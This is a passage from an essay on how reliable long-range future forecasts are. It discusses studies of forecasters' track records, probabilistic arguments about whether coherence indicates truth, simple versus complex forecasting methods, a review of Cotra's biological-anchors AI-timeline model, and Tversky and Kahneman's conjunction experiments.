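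Fye and her colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 percent of the time horizon. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. By this rule, about 38 or 39 percent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those for eleven years or more. The success rate fell even though the rule allows longer forecasts a wider margin, which is six years either way for a twenty-year forecast. Vinge's thirty-year forecast of 1993 would get nine years either way, so it could still succeed until 2032.

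Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) reported far higher accuracy. It covered 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020, taken from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts, giving partial credit for claims that were partly true, and the average score was 0.76.

The two studies used different criteria. Fye and her colleagues asked whether an event happened close to a particular year. Kott and Perconti required only that by 2020 some country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in experimental use, not that anyone had adopted it widely. Some of the claims were also easy to get right. In 1996, one source predicted a stealthy cruise missile, which the US Air Force already had.

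Kott and Perconti give an even higher figure, 89 percent, for forecasts that pointed towards promising research. They count a forecast as successful even if the technology still doesn't work, provided that it has made significant progress and people are still investing in it. This standard is convenient for them, since they were the chief scientist and the director of the Army's research laboratory. They acknowledge that they didn't count the important technologies that the forecasters failed to predict, and they say that such failures are just as serious.

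Their most useful result is that forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information averaged 0.87, while forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The gap remains if half-true claims count as failures, though the evidence for it is weaker. Fye and her colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, as Albright's panel had for computing and communication. The three groups used different grading rules, so the similar pattern they found probably isn't a product of the grading.

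Muehlhauser reviewed both studies in 2019 and concluded that they shared many of the usual problems with grading old forecasts. Neither provides much evidence about the forecasters' calibration, for example. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasts' caveats, so "X may be possible if research on Z goes well" became "X will be available by 2020".

### What better forecasters write

Few essayists have a long record to check, but readers can still examine their reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, used software to analyse the explanations people gave for their forecasts in tournaments. The best forecasters more often weighed considerations on both sides and tried to reconcile them. They also made more use of comparison classes, which are groups of similar past cases. For instance, someone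 judging whether a ceasefire will last might first look up how many comparable ceasefires survived a year, then adjust for what is unusual about this one. Training and teamwork that made forecasters more accurate also made their explanations more like those of the best forecasters.

These habits resemble those of Tetlock's foxes, and most grand futures essays show little of them. Kahn and Wiener used a kind of comparison class when they listed the shocks of the previous sixty-six years, but they then left such shocks out of their standard world. However, the findings about these habits come from short notes on questions that would soon be answered. An author who knows the findings can also add a paragraph of counterarguments and a few percentages without thinking any differently.

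Luu makes this complaint about recent AI forecasts. Karnofsky thinks they deserve more trust than Asimov's because their authors spent thousands of hours on them, considered objections and stated probabilities. Luu replies that the probabilities don't help if they come from a guess. In one report that Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 ran from 34 to 88 percent, depending on how much cheaper computing became after 2025. Luu thinks that assumption had no basis. He is right that a long analysis can conceal one decisive guess. But the report gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by about 2055, and AI has advanced so quickly since the report that this date now looks too late.

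### How much carries over to thirty-year essays

The effect of time horizon is the finding most likely to apply to grand essays, since it appears in both political and technological forecasts. Its size is hard to estimate for these essays because Fye and her colleagues excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers.

The warning about hedgehogs applies only partly to grand futures essays. Tetlock classified people, whereas a grand futures essay has one governing argument by definition, even if its author is a fox who publishes sensible probabilities elsewhere. Tetlock's questions were also mostly about political and economic events, which can depend on accidents. Luu notes that nobody could have foreseen the chain of coincidences that set off the Arab Spring, but that someone in 1980 could reasonably have guessed that computers would keep getting smaller and faster. One big idea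 may be enough to predict a steady trend like that, but it helps much less in predicting what people will do with the computers, as Dixon's phone lines show. Tetlock's results are therefore a better guide to an essay's claims about governments and society, and to its author's confidence, than to its central trend.

Fame distorts nearly all of these samples, and it can make the track record look better or worse than it is. Suppose that 200 writers each publish an essay on a different bold idea, and each idea has a 5 percent chance of being right. About ten will be right. Bold essays will look reliable if later readers remember only those ten, and worthless if they remember only the most embarrassing failures.

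The people on Wikipedia's list became famous as futurists, and Tetlock's results suggest that the media favour overconfident forecasters, so Luu's scores may be lower than a typical careful writer would get. Luu thought of his better predictors because they had been right, which pushes their scores up. Karnofsky avoided the most obvious bias by choosing authors famous for fiction, but Asimov's 1964 article became famous again in 2014 because so much of it had come true, and pieces like that are easier to find than forgotten ones. The works in the earlier sections of this history, from *The Year 2000* to *AI 2027*, all had to attract attention before anyone graded them. The Defense Department's sample is probably the least affected by this kind of selection, since its forecasts came from hundreds of little-known documents.

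## Does internal coherence make a forecast more likely to be true?

Track records can't show whether coherence makes a forecast more likely to be true, because nearly all grand essays on the future are coherent, leaving no incoherent group for comparison. Probability theory and experiments on judgment are more helpful. A contradiction means that some part of a forecast is wrong, but coherence is much weaker evidence that the forecast is true, and it provides little support unless the parts of the forecast rest on separate evidence.

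### Ten claims with a shared cause

Suppose an essay makes ten unrelated claims, each with a probability of 0.8. On average eight will come true. The chance that all ten will is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

Now suppose that the claims share a core assumption, such as cheap fusion power, which holds with probability 0.6. Each claim has a probability of 0.95 if the assumption holds and 0.575 if it fails. Each claim's overall probability is still

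0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.575 = 0.8

but the chance that all ten come true is now

0.6 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.4 × 0.575¹⁰ ≈ 0.36

| | Unrelated claims | Shared core assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each claim | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected number right | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that all ten are right | 0.107 | 0.36 |
| Chance that five or fewer are right | 0.03 | 0.17 |

When a forecast's claims depend on a shared cause, they succeed or fail together. This makes both complete success and embarrassing failure more likely, but it doesn't change the expected hit rate or the expected Brier score, which is 0.16 with or without the shared cause.

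The example also shows how a coherent essay can mislead. A reader absorbed in the story takes the core assumption for granted, so each claim looks 95 percent likely. The correct figure is 80 percent, because the assumption has a 40 percent chance of failing. A tight argument from fusion to farms and cities supports the 95 percent estimate for claims that rest on the assumption, but it doesn't support the 60 percent estimate for the assumption itself.

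### What coherence is good for

Contradictory probabilities can always be improved. *The Fusion Century*, the invented essay about Spain, gave a probability of 0.2 to a population above 60 million and 0.8 to a future that included it. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard repair, which replaces such numbers with the nearest ones that obey the rules of probability, in this case 0.5 for both. The table shows the average squared error before and after the repair.

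| What happens by 2040 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole future comes true | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| The population passes 60 million, but the rest fails | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| The population stays below 60 million | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The repaired numbers do better than the original ones whatever happens, but they are still no better than tossing a coin, because the repair removes a mistake without adding any knowledge about Spain or fusion.

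Comparing the parts of a forecast can also expose a bad premise. Patrick Dixon might have dropped his forecast of many phone lines in every home if he had compared it with his forecast about mobile phones.

A shared cause also makes a forecast easier to test early. If the first five of the ten connected claims come true, the probability of the core assumption rises from 0.6 to about 0.95, and the probability of the sixth claim rises from 0.8 to about 0.93. If the claims are unrelated, five successes give no information about the sixth. But this test works only if the early claims would be less likely without the core assumption. World3's rival scenarios were nearly the same in their early decades, so early results could do little to distinguish between them.

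The best argument for coherence is based on witness testimony. The philosopher C. I. Lewis pointed out in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story can become very credible, because they are unlikely to have all told the same falsehood. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 10 percent, and each witness is twice as likely to report it when it is true as when it is false. Each report then doubles the odds. One witness raises the probability to 18 percent, three to 47 percent and ten to 99 percent.

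### When agreement is evidence

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann worked out the conditions for this effect. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, consider n sources who each report one claim. Each source reports its claim with probability p if it is true and q if it is false, and x is q / p. Before anyone reports, a₀ is the probability that all the claims are true, a₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. After all the reports have come in, the probability that every claim is true is

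a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

How well the reports fit together affects their probability only if the sources are partly reliable. If the sources answer at random, p equals q and x is 1. The terms in the denominator then add up to 1, and the probability stays at a₀ however well the reports fit together. If the sources never report anything false, x is 0 and every claim is certain, so the fit doesn't matter either. The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued that agreement could make even worthless reports credible, as long as they were independent. Olsson (2002) proved in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that it can't, using the same definition of independence as Bovens and Hartmann.

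The sources also have to be independent, which Bovens and Hartmann explain with a murder case. One source says that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. This coherent story is weak evidence if the sources agreed on it beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it. An independent source reports a fact it observed, without being influenced by the other reports or the other facts.

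A grand essay about the future usually resembles the second case, because its author starts from one premise and infers the rest. Kurzweil's forecasts for computing and life expectancy fitted together because he applied the same rule of accelerating progress to both, so their agreement was not evidence about medicine. Ten reports based on one observation are worth about as much as one report, which in the earlier example means 18 percent instead of 99.

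Olsson notes that a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality. He also quotes Lewis, who gave a hypothesis no credit for coherence when it came from a theorist "whose enthusiasm runs away with his judgment".

Forecasts by different authors may not be independent either. Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all predicted humanlike AI by extending the same trend in computing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. Lovins's energy forecast was not independent of the Oak Ridge institute's similar one, which he cited.

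According to Olsson, agreement between reports is weaker evidence, but still evidence, when one has slightly influenced the other. Coherence can therefore make an essay somewhat more credible if its author found separate evidence for each part. Aschenbrenner's forecasts for chips, electricity and revenue can support one another to the extent that he checked each against its own data. Readers should ask how many of an essay's claims its author would still have made without the core assumption.

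### Can a more coherent story be less likely?

Adding a claim to a story can make the story more coherent but less likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates this with an animal called Tweety. One person says that Tweety is a bird and another says that Tweety can't fly, which is puzzling. A third says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how the first two can both be right. The philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued from a similar case that greater coherence can mean a lower probability of truth, since all three claims are less likely to be true together than the first two alone.

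Bovens and Olsson replied that the third report is new evidence, so the three claims after three reports can be more probable than the two claims after two. This works for witnesses, but an author who invents a link to hold a story together adds a claim without adding evidence. The link makes the essay more coherent and lowers the chance that all of it is true.

Even when sources are independent and partly reliable, the more coherent story isn't always more probable. The table shows two invented stories, each with three claims and a 10 percent chance of being entirely true before any source reports.

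| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 15% | 0% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 90% |
| All three false | 75% | 0% |
| Chance all are true after weak reports (x = 0.5) | 37% | 31% |
| Chance all are true after strong reports (x = 0.1) | 86% | 92% |

One common measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It gives Story A 0.4 and Story B 0.1. Story A is more likely to be true when the sources are weak, but Story B is more likely when they are strong. A measure that ranked B higher would be wrong when the sources are weak, so no measure based only on the claims can rank the stories correctly in both cases.

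Bovens and Hartmann proved their impossibility result in 2003 with pairs of stories like these. Olsson reached a similar conclusion in 2005 by considering two witnesses who say the same thing and whose reliability is uncertain. He showed that for any measure of coherence that distinguishes between such cases, there is some probability of the witnesses being reliable at which the more coherent case is less likely to be true.

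Olsson concluded that coherence does not reliably indicate truth. Bovens and Hartmann's conclusion was milder. They rank one story above another only if it scores higher at every level of reliability, and they leave pairs like A and B unranked. When two stories can be ranked, they think coherence gives a reason for belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several replies from defenders of coherence. Staffan Angere used computer simulations to show that, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set of claims is usually also the more probable one. Hartmann and Trpin, in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose a new measure and argue that it is a particularly good indicator of truth. These are good replies to the view that the impossibility results make coherence worthless, since a rule of thumb can be useful even if it has exceptions. But they don't show that an author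 can make a set of claims more credible by inferring them all from one premise.

Michael Huemer challenged the definition of independence and proposed a weaker one. Once the first witness has made a claim, the second only has to be more likely to repeat it if it is true than if it is false. This is reasonable, and it allows witnesses to have influenced each other a little. Most grand futures essays would still fail this test. For example, an author who has committed to cheap fusion will predict green farms in southern Spain whether or not they are going to appear.

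### Coherent probabilities and accuracy

Psychologists have tested whether people whose probability judgments are more coherent are also more accurate. Early studies found no consistent link. Collins and colleagues argue that those studies were too small to detect one and measured coherence and accuracy in ways that didn't match. Later researchers found a link and used it to improve group forecasts.

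Some researchers ask each forecaster several logically related questions and measure how far the answers are from the nearest coherent set. When they average the group's answers, they give more weight to people whose answers are closer to coherent. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd and colleagues, 2008) reports that this method improved group forecasts about sports and the economy. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang and colleagues, 2011) extends it to American presidential elections.

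The clearest account of why it works comes from two tasks that Collins and colleagues reanalysed. In the first, from *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2013), 58 psychology students gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, they judged how likely it was that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was either Armstrong or Aldrin. Someone who gives Armstrong 0.7 and Aldrin 0.2 should give 0.9 to "either Armstrong or Aldrin".

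In the second task, 2,858 people read statistics about the genes of two turtle species on a fictional island and estimated the missing figures. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the exact answers.

Weighting by coherence cut the average error by up to 21.4 percent in the general knowledge task and 38.0 percent in the turtle task, compared with giving everyone equal weight. Both figures are the best results from many combinations of group size and weighting formula.

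Collins and colleagues think the method worked for a different reason in each task. In the turtle task, people get the right answer by applying the rules of probability, so coherence directly produces accuracy. In the moon task, coherence is a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 1 for Armstrong, 0 for Aldrin and 1 for "one or the other", which is coherent even if they have never thought about the rules.

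The effect of question order supports this explanation. Some students saw the four statements about a topic together, and others saw them separated by all the other topics. Weighting by coherence helped much more when the statements were separated. A student who sees the statements together can make the numbers add up without knowing anything about the moon landing, but this is much harder for a student who is guessing when the statements are 60 questions apart.

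The same data show how coherence can mislead. A person who is certain that Aldrin was first is coherent but wrong. So many people in the turtle task were incoherent that the most extreme weighting left only a few with any influence. Four participants answered 50 percent to everything, which is coherent, and they sometimes lowered the accuracy of large groups. Coherence on one topic was also a poor guide to accuracy on another. In the general knowledge task, weighting people by their coherence on the other 59 topics improved accuracy only slightly, and hardly at all when the related statements appeared together.

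Other studies also link coherence to accuracy. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* cites research in which superforecasters did better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) introduces a questionnaire that tests how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. But in their 2021 talk *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho said that past accuracy consistently predicts a forecaster's accuracy better than any other factor, including coherence.

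These forecasters' coherence and accuracy may have a common cause. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) model people as estimating a probability by drawing mental samples, perhaps by recalling or imagining cases. In the model, drawing more samples makes people both more accurate and more coherent. On this account, adjusting estimates afterwards to make them add up would not bring the benefit of the extra samples.

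Among AI forecasters, too, the more consistent ones tend to be more accurate. FutureSearch compared nine AI forecasting agents and found a rank correlation of 0.85 between consistency and accuracy, where 1 means identical rankings. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports that certain checks correlate strongly with the Brier score, especially those involving conditional probabilities. One such check is whether the chance of a fusion plant, multiplied by the chance of green farms given the plant, equals the chance of both.

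### Why the result does not carry over to stories

These studies measure whether probabilities follow the rules of probability, and most grand essays about the future contain hardly any probabilities. When an author does give some, making them coherent is easy. An author who is certain of every claim in a consistent story has perfectly coherent probabilities, but will forecast very badly if the story's core assumption is wrong.

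The explanation for the moon task also doesn't apply to essays. Coherence was a sign of knowledge there because the students answered quickly, with related questions far apart, and couldn't go back and change their answers. An essayist sees all the claims together, as the students did in the condition that grouped related statements, but can also revise them for months until they fit, so the essay's coherence is mostly evidence of good editing.

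An author could make coherence more informative by estimating each part of a forecast separately before writing the story, then publishing the estimates unadjusted. Several people could also estimate different parts without seeing one another's answers. If the estimates still fitted together, that would be evidence for the forecast, because nobody had made them fit.

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished two standards for judging how well people think. Coherence is whether a person's judgments agree with one another, and correspondence is whether they agree with the facts. He argued that researchers reach different conclusions about human competence depending on which standard they choose. Readers can check a new forecast's coherence at once, but they may have to wait thirty years to see whether it matches the facts.

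A completely true forecast has to be coherent, since events that all happen must be compatible with one another. But many coherent futures are possible, and at most one of them will happen. The hard and soft energy paths that Lovins described in 1976 were each coherent, but the United States took neither. Predicting what would happen required evidence about prices, efficiency and politics, which a reader couldn't get by checking the two stories for contradictions.

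## Does covering more of the world make a forecast more accurate?

Covering more of the world makes a forecast more accurate only if the added parts matter a lot and the author can estimate them well. Authors can rarely make such estimates thirty years ahead. The result usually depends on a few core assumptions, and extra detail often changes little or increases the error.

An author can cover more of the world by adding domains, so that an essay about energy also describes cities, schools and wars. Adding them doesn't make the energy forecast more accurate, and the author is less familiar with the added subjects. Kahn and Wiener would have had a much higher hit rate if they had kept to computing and communication.

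An author can also add variables and links to the calculation behind a single figure. A forecast of energy use might account for prices, incomes and how well people insulate their houses. This detail could improve the forecast.

### What an extra link costs

Leaving out an important link biases a forecast, as when American energy forecasters ignored how people respond to higher prices. Adding the link can correct this, but the author then has to estimate its strength, and the estimate may be wrong.

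Suppose someone wants to forecast how much electricity household robots will use in 2055. The answer is the product of five factors: the number of households, the share that own a robot, the robots per owner, the hours of use and the power each robot draws. Suppose each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If all five errors go the same way, the result is off by

1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6

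If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the typical error is

1.5^√5 ≈ 2.5

| Number of factors | Typical error if independent | Error if all go the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 2.0 times | 3.4 times |
| 5 | 2.5 times | 7.6 times |
| 10 | 3.6 times | 58 times |

Guessing the total directly, perhaps by comparing robots with tumble dryers, would be more accurate than the five-factor calculation if the guess were within a factor of two, but less accurate if it might be off by a factor of ten. Estimating a sixth factor to within 1.5 is better than ignoring it if it would double the answer, but adds more error than it removes if it would change the answer by only 10 percent.

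The last column matters for grand futures essays because each author tends to err in the same direction throughout. An author who is excited about robots will probably overestimate ownership, hours and power together.

The political scientist William Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, advises forecasters to consider a wide range of influences first, so that they don't miss an important one, and then to build only some of them into the model. Poorly understood factors add error and make it harder to tell how large the error is.

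People's reactions are important to a forecast but hard to include. Ascher points out that governments in the early Club of Rome models do nothing about rising pollution or dwindling resources. But thinking through how governments will react doesn't seem to work well either. In a study of nine real conflicts, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong asked naval postgraduates and novices to think hard about each party's role and predict its decisions. Both groups did little better than guessing. When people acted out the roles instead, the error fell by 41 percent, which is some support for the wargames behind *AI 2027*.

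### Core assumptions and assumption drag

Ascher (1978), in *Forecasting*, compared fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology with what actually happened. He found that core assumptions mattered more than the method. Forecasters who tied energy use to economic growth were wrong whether they used a ruler or a large computer model. When the core assumption was right, a simple method was usually good enough.

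He also found that forecasters kept using core assumptions after events had overtaken them, which he called "assumption drag". This happens partly because a new trend looks like a temporary fluctuation at first. When birth rates fell in rich countries in the 1970s, many demographers expected them to recover, so they forecast too many births. The US Department of the Interior lowered its energy forecast after the oil embargo, but not nearly enough. Forecasters can't avoid the problem by reacting to every change, because they would then mistake temporary fluctuations for new trends.

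A large model can make assumption drag worse. Craig and colleagues warn that keeping big models up to date takes so much work that their owners have too little time left for the data and scenarios. They also report that Ascher expected short-range forecasts to improve but not long-range ones, because society changes quickly and in unexpected ways.

*Conditional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Glas and Heinisch, 2021) found that professional economic forecasters could considerably improve their accuracy with better assumptions about outside conditions, especially oil prices and interest rates.

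### Simple and complex methods

Armstrong surveyed 21 econometricians for *Forecasting with Econometric Methods* (1978), and 72 percent agreed that more complex methods give more accurate forecasts. He found little support for this view in the published studies.

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. In 84 percent of them, the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or more accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had errors 27 percent larger on average than simple ones.

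Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, regardless of how many variables it has. One of their best examples of a simple method has 27. It comes from research on American presidential elections, where nine established models each used a few variables, weighted to best fit past elections. There have been few such elections, so those weights partly reflect chance. A model that gave all 27 variables equal weight had errors 48 percent smaller than those of the typical original model. Covering more helped because the new model didn't have to estimate a separate weight for each variable.

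Green and Armstrong call their assessments crude and don't claim their review is complete. They also judged for themselves which methods were complex, and both had long favoured simple ones. Most of the comparisons involve extending a data series by a few months or years, which is very different from forecasting a whole society.

Much of their evidence comes from competitions organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. Contestants forecast hundreds or thousands of real data series, such as monthly sales, and the organisers compare the forecasts with what happened. Green and Armstrong calculate that the simplest suitable methods had errors 34 percent smaller than the complex ones in the first competition (1982), 27 percent smaller in the second (1993) and only about 1 percent smaller in the third (2000). They think the gap narrowed because contestants had learned how hard simple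 methods are to beat and had stopped entering the worst complex ones.

In early 2018, Makridakis and his colleagues tested eight machine-learning methods against eight simpler statistical ones and found the statistical methods more accurate, as The Global Treasurer's *“Simple” forecasting methods are still better* (2018) reported. But complex methods won the next two competitions. The winner of the fourth competition, later in 2018, combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a weighted average that gives the most weight to recent figures. Across 100,000 series, it was nearly 10 percent more accurate than the organisers' simple benchmark, though methods that used only machine learning did badly. In the fifth competition, in 2020, contestants forecast sales at the American retailer Walmart. Machine-learning methods took the top places, and the winner's error was about 22 percent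 smaller than that of the best simple benchmark. Green and Armstrong's advice to accept only simple methods is therefore out of date, at least for forecasts like these.

### When complexity helps

The Walmart contestants had years of daily sales for thousands of similar products. Shoppers behaved much the same from month to month, and the forecasts covered only 28 days, so contestants could quickly test ideas on past data. Complex methods need ample data, stable patterns and fast feedback.

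Craig and his colleagues describe a similar test from James Hodges and James Dewar. A model warrants high confidence only if people can observe the situation and collect plenty of accurate data on it, and if the situation's structure stays the same over time and under conditions that the model leaves out. Satellite orbits pass this test, but long-range energy forecasts fail it because the structure changes, as it did after 1973. Craig and his colleagues also discuss electricity companies whose complex economic models did no better than extending trends or using judgment, even over the ten years from 1972 to 1982.

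An essay about the next thirty years has none of these advantages. Its author has only one history to learn from, expects the structure to change, and learns the result too late to revise the method.

Detail can still help over long periods when the subject changes slowly and is well measured. Demographers divide a population by age and sex and apply birth and death rates to each group. This takes many numbers, but censuses provide most of them, and everyone ages at the same speed. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) found that one projection of world population was off by only 4 percent after about 40 years, but projections for single countries were off by an average of 14 percent after 25 years.

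Detail can also reveal a limit that doesn't show up in a trend line. In the late 1970s, California's energy planners noticed that nearly every home in the Sacramento Valley already had air conditioning, and correctly concluded that growth in electricity use was likely to slow.

### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is a modern example of a model with many parts. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast when someone could train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, an explanation published by Astral Codex Ten, describes the first steps of her method:

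1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a neural network of that size with current methods.
3. Reduce this amount over time for algorithmic progress, since better methods need less computation.

Cotra then worked out when a company could afford the training, given the falling price of computing and growing budgets. Nobody knew which biological comparison to use in the second step, so she took a weighted average of several. The most extreme was the computation done by every animal brain in the history of evolution. Her median date for transformative AI was in the 2050s.

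That date now looks about twenty years too late, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) by Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with figures from Epoch AI. Crox checked Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, but most of the findings apply to Cotra's model too.

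Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, so she more or less predicted the enormous growth in data centres. But she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and Epoch put the figure at 200 percent. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 percent a year. She lowered that rate because researchers had been working directly on that narrow task and progress on transformative AI might be slower.

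Both the source and the adjustment made her estimate too low. Later research found that algorithmic progress can appear ten times faster on one task than on another. Matching AlexNet had become easy and few improvements were left to find, while the most advanced AI still had plenty of room to improve.

A simplified version of the model shows how much this mattered. If effective compute has to grow a trillionfold, roughly the distance Alexander describes, then

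years to wait = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, while Epoch's figure was 10.7. The other rows change only the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | 2.8 times | 27 |
| Cotra's estimate (30% a year) | 3.6 times | 22 |
| The image-recognition rate (68%) | 4.7 times | 18 |
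| Epoch's rate (200%) | 8.3 times | 13 |
| All of Epoch's figures | 10.7 times | 12 |

(Cotra's full model gave a later date than 22 years from 2020, partly because it let growth in spending slow down eventually.)

Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress added about nine years to the wait. Leaving out the growing length of training runs, which seems to account for most of the gap between the last two rows, added only about one year. Cotra was still right to include algorithmic progress, since her poor estimate was better than assuming none.

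The biological comparisons were the most elaborate part of the model, but Alexander reports that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. While many critics had attacked these strange comparisons, a blogger called Nostalgebraist argued that the result depended on computing continuing to get cheaper. Nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress had very little support, which turned out to be the more important point.

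*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes that most of the model held up. It argues that the hard part was estimating how much computation such AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Kokotajlo has praised the model, but he replaced that part with his own estimate. Nobody can settle this yet, because the true requirement is still unknown.

### The case for explicit models

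The failure of Cotra's forecast can also count in favour of models like hers. Because she published each estimate separately, critics could find the bad one and replace it. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version, the date moved from 2043 to 2030. If Cotra had only written in an essay that transformative AI would probably arrive in the 2050s, readers could have seen that the date looked wrong but not why.

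She had even told readers that she had spent "the least time" on algorithmic progress. The energy analyst Jonathan Koomey recommends this kind of openness in a Berkeley Lab article, saying that every forecast has hidden assumptions and that the best forecasters make them explicit.

This is a good argument for writing models down, but writing a model down doesn't make its first forecast more accurate. People who relied on Cotra's report in 2020 got a date that was probably much too late, and the model gave less than a 10 percent chance of AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Using a range for that rate would have widened the spread of dates and shown how much the forecast depended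 on it.

Correcting one number can also lead a forecaster to adjust the others, if the new date is startling, until it looks reasonable again. This is easier in a model with more adjustable numbers. A computer can also do it without anyone intending it, as when the recalibration of World3 produced an impossibly large labour force. Even a model with few parts can be fragile, as the *AI 2027* timelines model is.

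Correcting a model works best when each part has its own data and those data arrive well before the final result. Researchers can measure spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress every year, but they can't measure how much computation transformative AI requires until someone has built it.

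## Why do detailed and coherent futures persuade, and what follows when they do?

Extra detail can make a forecast more convincing, though it often does little for its accuracy. A plausible cause makes an outcome easier to picture, and people tend to think things they can easily picture are likely. Experiments show this clearly for short descriptions of single events, but much less clearly for whole essays. People who believe a forecast may act on it, which can help bring about or prevent what it describes.

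### The invasion of Poland

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts. One group judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group judged how likely it was that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and this suspension would happen. Tversky and Kahneman made the same comparison for a fall in oil consumption, and gave 245 students a similar question about a flood. The table shows the average answers (geometric means, which a few very high answers don't distort much).

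| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30 percent | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The longer descriptions can't be more probable than the shorter ones, so the groups' answers contradict each other. This is evidence that added detail led people to assign a higher probability to an event, but not that it made them confident the event would happen. The forecasters who read about Poland still thought a break in relations very unlikely, and no break occurred.

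The lower figure may have been the mistake. Perhaps the question reminded the group that gave the higher figure of a realistic route to a crisis that the other group had overlooked. The experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth. Readers may likewise learn about a real danger from a long essay.

But the effect also appears when the cause is common knowledge, as with age and heart attacks. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey of adult men. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second answer was chosen by 58 percent, but by only 29 percent when the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr. G. The link between age and heart attacks accounted for much of the effect.

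A motive has the same effect in a crime story. Students thought it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive makes an act seem more likely when it explains the act well, is fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader. Grand futures essays are full of causes like this. Few people would think of fusion power as a reason for Spain's population to grow, but it sounds sensible once someone explains that fusion could power desalination and the water could keep farms green.

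Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to ask how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. Students asked directly what percentage of the men over 55 had had heart attacks gave an average answer of 59 percent. Students who made the error had estimated that 45 percent of the whole sample were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Since this figure was lower, they had not simply confused the two questions, but thinking about the easier one seems to have raised their estimates.

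### How much survives the objections

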